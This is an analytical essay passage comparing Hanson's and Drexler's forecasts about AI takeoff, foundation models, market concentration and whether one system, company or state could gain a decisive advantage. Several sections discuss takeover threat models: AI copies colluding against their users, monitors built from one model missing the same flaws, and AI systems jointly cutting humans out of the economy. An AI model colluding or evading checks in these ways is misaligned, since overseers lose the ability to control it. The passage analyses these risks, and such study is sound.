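Automating the first task costs the same whether the model is shared across tasks or built for that task alone. After that, a world with a shared model can automate nearly everything almost at once, while building a hundred separate models would cost most of a year's world output. Barnett called the shared-model case one big innovation lump, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

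I think it is wrong to call this lumpy progress, because the $999 billion is a lump of spending that could pay for thousands of small improvements in data, chips and training methods. The result becomes useful suddenly, as the first airplane that could cross the Atlantic did. Barnett also noted that generality grows by degrees, since each version of GPT was more general than the last. He guessed that going from models that can automate a few valuable tasks to models that can automate almost everything people do would take between a hundred thousand and ten billion times as much training compute. If the true factor is near the low end, the transition could be fast even though no single step is large.

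When Drexler looked back at his report the same year, he thought its abstract model still fitted events quite well, but he admitted that language models had turned out very different from anything he had expected. He had imagined specialized systems doing specialized work, but now one general technology could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that an all-purpose system would be more complicated than a set of services, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

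Drexler's defense was that general models make specialization easier. A developer can fit one model to a particular role with extra training, or just with written instructions, and the result is often cheaper and more reliable for that job. This is true, so a service can still be understood as a role. But it doesn't support the expectation of many separately built systems, which is what made the 2019 report reassuring to many readers.

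### General and specialized models since 2025

Mathematics competitions allow a fairly clean comparison of specialized and general systems. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems solved four of the six. In 2025 a version of the company's general model, Gemini, worked from the problems in ordinary English and solved five. OpenAI got the same score with a general reasoning model. This fits Shah's forecast well, since a structured system came first and a more general one overtook it a year later. It also fits Drexler's remark about specialization, because Google had given its model extra training in mathematics and a collection of good solutions.

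General models also do work that matters more to this debate. The models that broke into the UK government's hardest test network also write essays and software, and general models do much of the AI research at Anthropic. Specialized systems such as AlphaFold have survived where the data look nothing like text.

Cost is the other reason to specialize. A large model is expensive to run, so a company that only needs translation would rather use a small one. Barnett expected a model that acts as a chief executive to stay extremely general, because almost any knowledge might be useful in that job, but thought a translator could be much smaller. OpenAI built this kind of choice into ChatGPT in August 2025 with GPT-5, which came with a router that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length. Drexler had predicted in 2023 that the best general systems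 would use several models even for language.

Companies also split large jobs among copies of a model. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research tool in which one model plans a search and hands parts of it to several others working in parallel. On the company's own test, the group did about 90 percent better than a single model. It also used about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat. Anthropic found that the method suited broad searches, whose parts are largely independent, better than most programming, where each agent's work depends more on what the others are doing. Teams of agents have since become common in programming too.

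These teams show that much valuable work can be divided, as Drexler said. They don't show that the work needs different systems, since the members of a team are often the same model with different instructions. Dividing the work takes extra computing, which plays the role of Coase's transaction costs. As this overhead falls, developers can divide more kinds of work. But better models can also do more of the work alone, so teams won't necessarily get larger.

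### One model, many copies, one owner

People often say "one AI" when they mean one trained model, one running program or one company. There can be just one of any of these and many of the others.

| Arrangement | Trained models | Running copies | Owners or operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company sells access to its only model | One | Many | One |
| Thousands of companies run the same downloadable model | One | Many | Many |
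| A company runs separate models for driving, translation and coding | Many | Many | One |
| Specialist firms each sell a model of their own | Many | Many | Many |

Hanson and many of Drexler's readers had the bottom row in mind. The market of 2026 is mostly a mixture of the top two.

The number of models matters because copies share their faults. Suppose a checker misses one dangerous flaw in ten. Three checkers that make independent mistakes would all miss only one flaw in a thousand. Three copies of one model may miss nearly the same flaws, so the second and third add little. Drexler's report lists large numbers and diversity as obstacles to AI systems colluding against their users, and similarity as an aid to it. A million copies of one model are numerous but not very diverse, although different training and instructions can restore some diversity. Barnett saw a possible benefit in shared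 origins, because a few common ancestors are easier to control than thousands of unrelated systems.

When many copies of an AI system run at once, each may have a small job and no memory of the others, as Drexler wanted for services. This lasts only as long as whoever runs the copies keeps their jobs separate.

A company that serves a model from its own computers can update every copy overnight, cut off a customer, or set all the copies to work on one project. Nobody can do this with a downloadable model once other people have it. Whether a model concentrates power or becomes a widely shared tool can therefore depend on how it is released.

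### How concentrated is the market?

Barnett expected only a few firms to survive as foundation model developers, because the fixed cost is so high. He thought a developer using a hundredth of the leader's computing power would have almost no customers. The market has turned out a little more open than his forecast suggests. Chinese developers with less than a tenth of Anthropic's computing budget make models good enough for many paying customers. No firm has yet shown that it can compete using a hundredth of the leader's computing power.

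Economists measure market concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results. Four equal firms give 4 × 25², or 2,500. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. At Parekh's revenue figures ($81 billion and about $70 billion a year), Anthropic and OpenAI alone would push the total past 1,800 unless all other developers together earn more than about $100 billion a year. This calculation is rough because it treats chatbots for the public and models for businesses as one market. Even so, the firms look much lumpier than the tasks. Marx predicted that capital would become concentrated as large firms absorbed their rivals. The trend fits his prediction, but Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly equal in size and compete hard, and neither has absorbed the other.

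Make-or-buy theory also helps explain the behavior of smaller firms around the large AI developers. Many buy a model from a developer and build a product on top, which is cheap as long as they can switch suppliers. It becomes risky when the supplier is also a competitor. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, Anthropic sharply cut its supply of models to the company with only a few days' notice. That October, the company behind Cursor, a rival programming tool, released its own coding model while still selling access to other companies' models. Williamson's theory predicts this choice, since a firm that depends on one supplier has a reason to make what it used to buy.

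## Do the two views deny one system a decisive advantage for the same reasons?

Hanson and Drexler both doubt that a single self-improving AI system will overtake everything else, but their arguments depend on different premises. In the table, "needs" means that an author's argument fails without the premise, and "accepts" means that he agrees with the premise but his argument works without it.

| Premise | Hanson | Drexler |
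|---|---|---|
| Progress comes mostly from small innovations | Needs, unless large ones leak at once | Accepts |
| Bounded systems can share out most valuable work | Accepts | Needs |
| Advances spread to rivals before the leader can pull away | Needs | Leaves open |
| AI could make progress far faster than it is today | Accepts | Accepts |
| People can get the full value of AI without AGI agents | Leaves open | Needs |
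| One self-improving system will be the engine of progress | Rejects | Rejects |
| One AI system could dominate the world | Rejects as very unlikely | Rejects if the world prepares |
| One company could dominate the world by using AI | Rejects as very unlikely | Accepts as possible |
| One state could dominate the world by using AI | Rejects for a small country | Accepts as possible |

The two views fully agree only on the speed of progress and what drives it. They differ most on the last two rows of the table, which matter a great deal to anyone who fears a powerful owner of AI as much as the AI itself.

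### The size of innovations and the size of tasks

Drexler expects people to automate AI research bit by bit, and writes that "there need be no technological discontinuities". This is a weaker claim than predicting that there will be none, and his model would still hold if one occurred. He works through a case that starts after a breakthrough, when developers already have powerful AI systems they neither understand nor trust.

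In that case, Drexler proposes making such systems compete to write the most compact "learning kernel", a program that can learn to translate, prove theorems, design spacecraft or do almost any other job, given the right training data. The competition would penalize length, so the winning programs would contain almost no knowledge of geography, history or people on which to base a dangerous plan. Developers could then train a separate service from the kernel for each job.

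Hanson thinks intelligence consists of a great many small tools, so there is no compact core to find. A short program that can learn nearly anything would be close to such a core. If somebody found one, it would be among the largest innovations in history, and Drexler's services could all be built on it.

Hanson has argued that the two kinds of lumpiness go together. In September 2019, seven months after distinguishing them in his post on Drexler, he told AI Impacts that most of the value of tools in industry, school and work is in specific ones. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations must be small as well. For example, making one of a thousand equally valuable tools 20 percent better adds only 0.02 percent to their total value.

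This argument works only if each innovation improves one tool at a time. If all thousand tools run on the same foundation model, a better training method could make every tool 20 percent better, which raises the total by 20 percent. So when tools share a model, the small size of their tasks is weak evidence that innovations will be small. General ability doesn't imply a large innovation either. Hanson thinks human minds, which are very general, came from modest improvements in watching, imitating and controlling fine movements.

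### Leakage between companies and within them

In 2008 Yudkowsky described and rejected something very like Drexler's model. He imagined an economy of AI systems that trade knowledge and skills and go through a "collective FOOM", although no single system could do all the work. He thought this could not happen because AI systems with different designs could not exchange what they had learned. Two systems that had each learned about apples would in effect think about them in different languages.

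Hanson replied, in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, that AI visionaries use incompatible approaches but commercial software developers try much harder to share standards. Events have supported his view that AI systems can share content, but they don't do it through common formats like Cyc's, as he hoped. Models with quite different internal designs exchange ordinary text and computer code, and developers train new models on the output of old ones.

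Drexler's services also have to exchange results, but they can do that inside one company. A chip design service, for example, can send its work to a testing service without any outsider seeing it. Hanson's argument requires advances to spread between companies, so it would fail if companies kept their advances secret, while Drexler's model of research would still hold.

### Speed and agents

Neither author relies on slow progress. According to *Drexler on AI Risk*, Drexler doesn't dispute a fairly sudden intelligence explosion in the near future, and Hanson expects an economy that doubles every few months or faster. Hanson does find some extra reassurance in his estimate that the transition will last about a decade, which he thinks would give developers plenty of time to notice problems through ordinary testing. Drexler makes no assumption about pace, so a one-year transition would weaken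 Hanson's case more directly.

Hanson's future can also contain many agents. In 2008 he expected AI systems to live peacefully with people for much the same reasons that strangers do now. Property rights and contracts let both sides gain, and AI systems that exterminated humans would threaten the institutions that kept them at peace with each other. He compared risky AI systems to pit bulls, whose owners should have to show that they can pay for any harm, perhaps by buying insurance.

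In 2023 Hanson compared controlling AI with controlling the people who run large organizations. Leaders take "rents", meaning extra income at the expense of owners, customers and suppliers, and competition keeps these tolerable. He thought people could live with AI systems that took two or four times as much. He expected some ventures to suffer the equivalent of a coup, but thought humanity would be fine as long as each venture was a small part of the world.

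Drexler wants to avoid most of this problem by giving AI systems bounded jobs, and to have defenses ready for any ambitious agents that people build anyway. If ambitious agents turn out to be common, one of Drexler's important premises is false, but Hanson's view still holds unless one of those agents gets far ahead. If one company ends up running all the services, Hanson would be wrong rather than Drexler.

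### Four possible worlds

Innovations can be small or large, and services can be narrow or wide. All four combinations are possible, and each could plausibly turn out in more than one way.

If innovations are small and services are narrow, a hospital might buy AI services to read scans, schedule operations and check prescriptions, all from unrelated suppliers. The suppliers would make hundreds of small improvements a year, and their rivals would copy the useful ones within months. Hanson's and Drexler's arguments both apply here and support each other. A government could still take over the whole industry, but only by law or by force, because no discovery would give it control.

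Small innovations can also produce a few rival general systems. Suppose three companies each train one model that does legal research, writes software and plans experiments. Each new version contains hundreds of small improvements, and the three models stay within a few months of one another. This is fairly close to the market of 2026. Hanson is right here that nobody is far ahead, but each model combines most of the abilities that Drexler hoped to keep separate. People are safe from any one model mainly because the other two exist, and a merger of the three companies would remove that protection without any further innovation.

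Suppose one laboratory discovers a training method that needs a hundredth of the usual data, and keeps it secret. It trains ten thousand narrow services, none of which makes plans beyond its current job. One drafts contracts, one designs chips and one finds weaknesses in software. The laboratory rents out the contract service but keeps the other two. Two years later it has by far the best chips and can break into its rivals' computers at will. Drexler's premises about tasks and agents all hold, but the laboratory still has a decisive strategic advantage.

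The last combination, a large innovation and a wide system, is Yudkowsky's scenario, which in 2011 he called "a brain in a box in a basement". A small group finds a simple and powerful way of learning, and its system soon outperforms every specialist at nearly everything. In this scenario, neither Hanson's premise about innovations nor Drexler's about tasks holds. But if a member of the group publishes the method in its first month, hundreds of laboratories may have similar systems by the end of the year. Hanson's conclusion that no one system gains a decisive advantage could then hold even after a discovery this large.

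In the futures Hanson and Drexler describe, whether anyone dominates depends mostly on who else gets the same abilities and who owns the systems. The small innovations Hanson expects make it easier for rivals to keep up, and the narrow services Drexler describes are easier for their owners to control, but neither guarantees that there will be many owners.

### Common ground since 1999

Hanson held a view much like Drexler's long before the 2019 report, and at the time he used it against Drexler. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argued that futurists imagine technologies that depend far too little on the rest of the world. His examples included self-sufficient space colonies, a single program with human-like common sense, and a "local singularity", in which a small country or large corporation keeps improving its own technology until it can take over everything. Modern people are rich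 because of a worldwide division of labor, and he didn't expect anyone to give that up soon.

Hanson predicted that software would be "collectively much smarter than people" long before anyone bothered to build a single module that could pass for a person in conversation. Drexler's AI services are a more detailed version of the same idea. In fact, language models could pass for people in short typed conversations while no software could yet do many ordinary jobs. This counts against both men because they share this part of the forecast.

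Hanson also used Drexler's early work on nanotechnology as an example. Drexler first described tiny machines that could move around and copy themselves from whatever materials they found. He later preferred refrigerator-sized factories that could make almost any product, including more factories. Hanson thought even these were too independent. By his figures, manufacturing took about 15 percent of GDP and its physical capital only about 5 percent, so cheap equipment alone would save fairly little. A factory that made everything cheap would also have to handle its own quality control, waste and breakdowns, which would take very advanced AI.

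McCluskey, who wrote *Drexler on AI Risk*, thinks Drexler made the same change in both of his careers, first replacing self-replicating machines with factories and later replacing self-improving AI with AI services. *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes this comparison with apparent approval. If McCluskey is right, Drexler spent decades moving toward the position from which Hanson had criticized him.

Hanson and Drexler also both dislike Yudkowsky's remedy, which was for careful developers to build an AI with reliably good values before anybody built one without them. Yudkowsky expected such an AI to become far more powerful than anything else. Hanson warned that most people who thought the plan could work would see it as an act of war, however kind the AI's values were supposed to be. Drexler thinks people would never agree on a definition of human values or trust a machine to optimize the world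 for them. He also expects powerful governments to stop an attempt before it succeeds. Yudkowsky answered Hanson that the AI would carry out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection, rather than what its programmers wanted. Hanson replied that one group would still be choosing this procedure for everybody.

Others have compared the two views, though mostly briefly. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* has a table comparing several forecasts. It lists "No" for both Hanson and Drexler on whether one project will suddenly have much more advanced AI than everyone else combined. It lists "No" for Hanson and "No?" for Drexler on whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

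The page's answer for Drexler should probably be more tentative, since his report explicitly says that AI research could give the leader a decisive advantage. The page also lists "No?" for both men on whether there will be an intelligence explosion, which fits neither of them well. Drexler thinks automated research is the most direct path to one. The page's notes quote Hanson as saying that he never denied an AI economy would grow faster, and that the issue was how fast one system would grow relative to the rest of the world.

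### A venture's share and an owner's power

Hanson compares the size of one venture with the size of everything else, and in 2008 he put numbers on the comparison. The world has about ten billion people, so he reasoned that anything able to take it over must be roughly ten billion times as capable as one person. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario would start out far less capable than a person, so Hanson guessed that it would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. He put that at sixty doublings, though twenty orders of magnitude is about sixty-six.

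Three days earlier, he had imagined twenty deep insights, each of which doubled the system's effectiveness. Together they would multiply its ability by about a million, which he called nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky objected to the later estimate because he didn't think the growth would all happen in a week. He expected an AI to take some years to reach a critical point, and then to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could build advanced nanotechnology, which would provide the rest of the growth.

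Hanson's calculation works well against a takeover by a small project in a basement, but the leading projects are now much larger. Anthropic's annualized revenue would have to double only ten or eleven times to match world output. If each of Hanson's twenty insights doubled what the company could do, and its income grew in proportion, about half of them would be enough. Income wouldn't grow that neatly, because a company needs customers who can pay, and prices fall when a product becomes abundant. Even so, the calculation gets weaker as the leading project grows, because it depends on that project starting out tiny.

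Hanson's own account of history also suggests he should worry more about regions than about companies. In a 2011 public debate at the trading firm Jane Street, he and Yudkowsky argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would come to dominate more of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Hanson said farming had spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through their neighbors copying and marrying them. Edinburgh, where he placed the start of the Industrial Revolution, gained some advantage, but he conceded that Northern Europe "did more like take over the world".

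Edinburgh didn't rule Northern Europe, because the two needed each other and ideas moved freely between them. But Northern Europeans still colonized other peoples. The same could happen with AI if advances spread quickly within one country and slowly across its borders. Its companies would stay close to one another in capability, as Hanson expects, while the country as a whole pulled ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson himself lists legal barriers to sharing among the things that spread competitors apart.

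It is hard to say how Drexler would have voted in that debate, because his report is mostly about how people can organize AI abilities and leaves open who would own them. In his preface, he suggests that what AI systems might choose to do is a relatively manageable problem, and that his work points instead to what people might choose to do with them. So a takeover by a government would count heavily against Hanson's forecast, but it would be a kind of disaster Drexler had warned about.

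### Objections that hurt both views

Progress can be very fast without being lumpy. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a sudden jump from growth that is rapid but continuous. It argues that when safety researchers changed their arguments, they mostly became less confident that a jump would happen and kept their other assumptions. If growth is fast enough and the leader's head start doesn't shrink in calendar time, the leader can end up far ahead without any single big innovation.

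If one project quickly pulled far ahead, it would directly contradict Hanson's forecast that no venture will. Drexler's model of research could still hold, since the leader might use only bounded services. But Drexler also expects AI abilities to be widely spread, and he wants the world to build strong defenses before anyone has a dangerous agent. A project that took the lead quickly could prevent both.

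Secrecy is also a problem for both of them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that his argument didn't depend on a takeover in a week and would work just as well if the growth took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult "but is hardly unheard-of".

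Hanson was right that a powerful project is hard to conceal, but a company may only have to hide its methods. Outsiders know that Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger unreleased models, but knowing this doesn't let rivals use or copy them. Secrecy also removes one of Drexler's safeguards. He wants different AI systems to check one another, but if they all belong to the same secretive owner, they will probably check only what the owner tells them to.

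AI systems could also take over without any single system dominating. A commenter on *[Linkpost] Robin Hanson*, a discussion of Hanson's case for waiting before working on AI risk, points out that some people who expect smooth progress still fear AI coups, and gives the example of Paul Christiano, who had debated decisive advantages with Kokotajlo. Yudkowsky had raised a similar worry in 2008. He thought that if AI systems as a group were far ahead of people and had no attachment to them, they could easily agree to cut slow, defenseless humans out of the economy.

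Hanson answered that it would be far from easy, because large-scale coordination depends on institutions that the AI systems would have to break for humans while preserving for themselves. The historical evidence for this is mixed, since many societies have kept their own property rights intact while taking other people's land. Drexler relies more on design, and expects varied systems with opposing jobs to find collusion difficult. This is less reassuring if the systems are all copies of one model. People could still lose control even if Hanson and Drexler are right that no single system takes over.

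### Objections that hurt only one

A single large insight would weaken Hanson's argument if its owner could keep it private. It wouldn't necessarily weaken Drexler's, which doesn't depend on how often researchers make large discoveries. Hanson's argument is also more vulnerable to doubts about economic history. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, by a writer who has long shared Yudkowsky's worries, begins with Hanson's projection from past growth and finds his overall case unpersuasive. If three or four transitions in two million years are too few to predict the next one, Hanson loses much of his reason to expect a broad takeoff. Drexler's argument doesn't depend on that history, because his main evidence is how people develop software and AI.

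Tasks that are hard to divide are a much bigger problem for Drexler's view than for Hanson's. *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes Richard Ngo, who expects agents to overtake sets of services eventually because they will have a more efficient internal structure and will try harder to improve themselves. If he is right, competition will push developers toward the agents that Drexler hopes they can do without. Hanson can accept all of this as long as several such agents, with different owners, stay close to one another in ability.

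Foundation models affect the two views in the same uneven way. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett's essay on foundation models, keeps much of the services model but drops the idea of a separately trained system for every job. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy thinks AI is moving toward one huge system that acts as a unified entity, and that Yudkowsky's views from around 2017 now look more prophetic than Drexler's.

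The commenter is right that one model now does work that Drexler expected many to do, but it is less clear that the model acts as a unified entity. When a million people use it at once, its copies work on unrelated requests, and some may be helping opposite sides of the same lawsuit. The company that owns the model could direct all the copies toward one goal, but that would be the company's decision. For Hanson, general models matter mainly because they are so expensive that fewer companies can compete.

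Cheap hardware might strengthen Hanson's argument while weakening Drexler's. McCluskey points out that if Drexler is right that existing machines match the human brain, the first group to build a dangerous agent might be a poorly funded startup or a lone hacker, who would be more tempted to gamble than a large company. He thinks one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis is the assumption that responsible organizations will reach that capability first. In Hanson's model, more builders would mean more rivals, more copying and a smaller share of the world for each.
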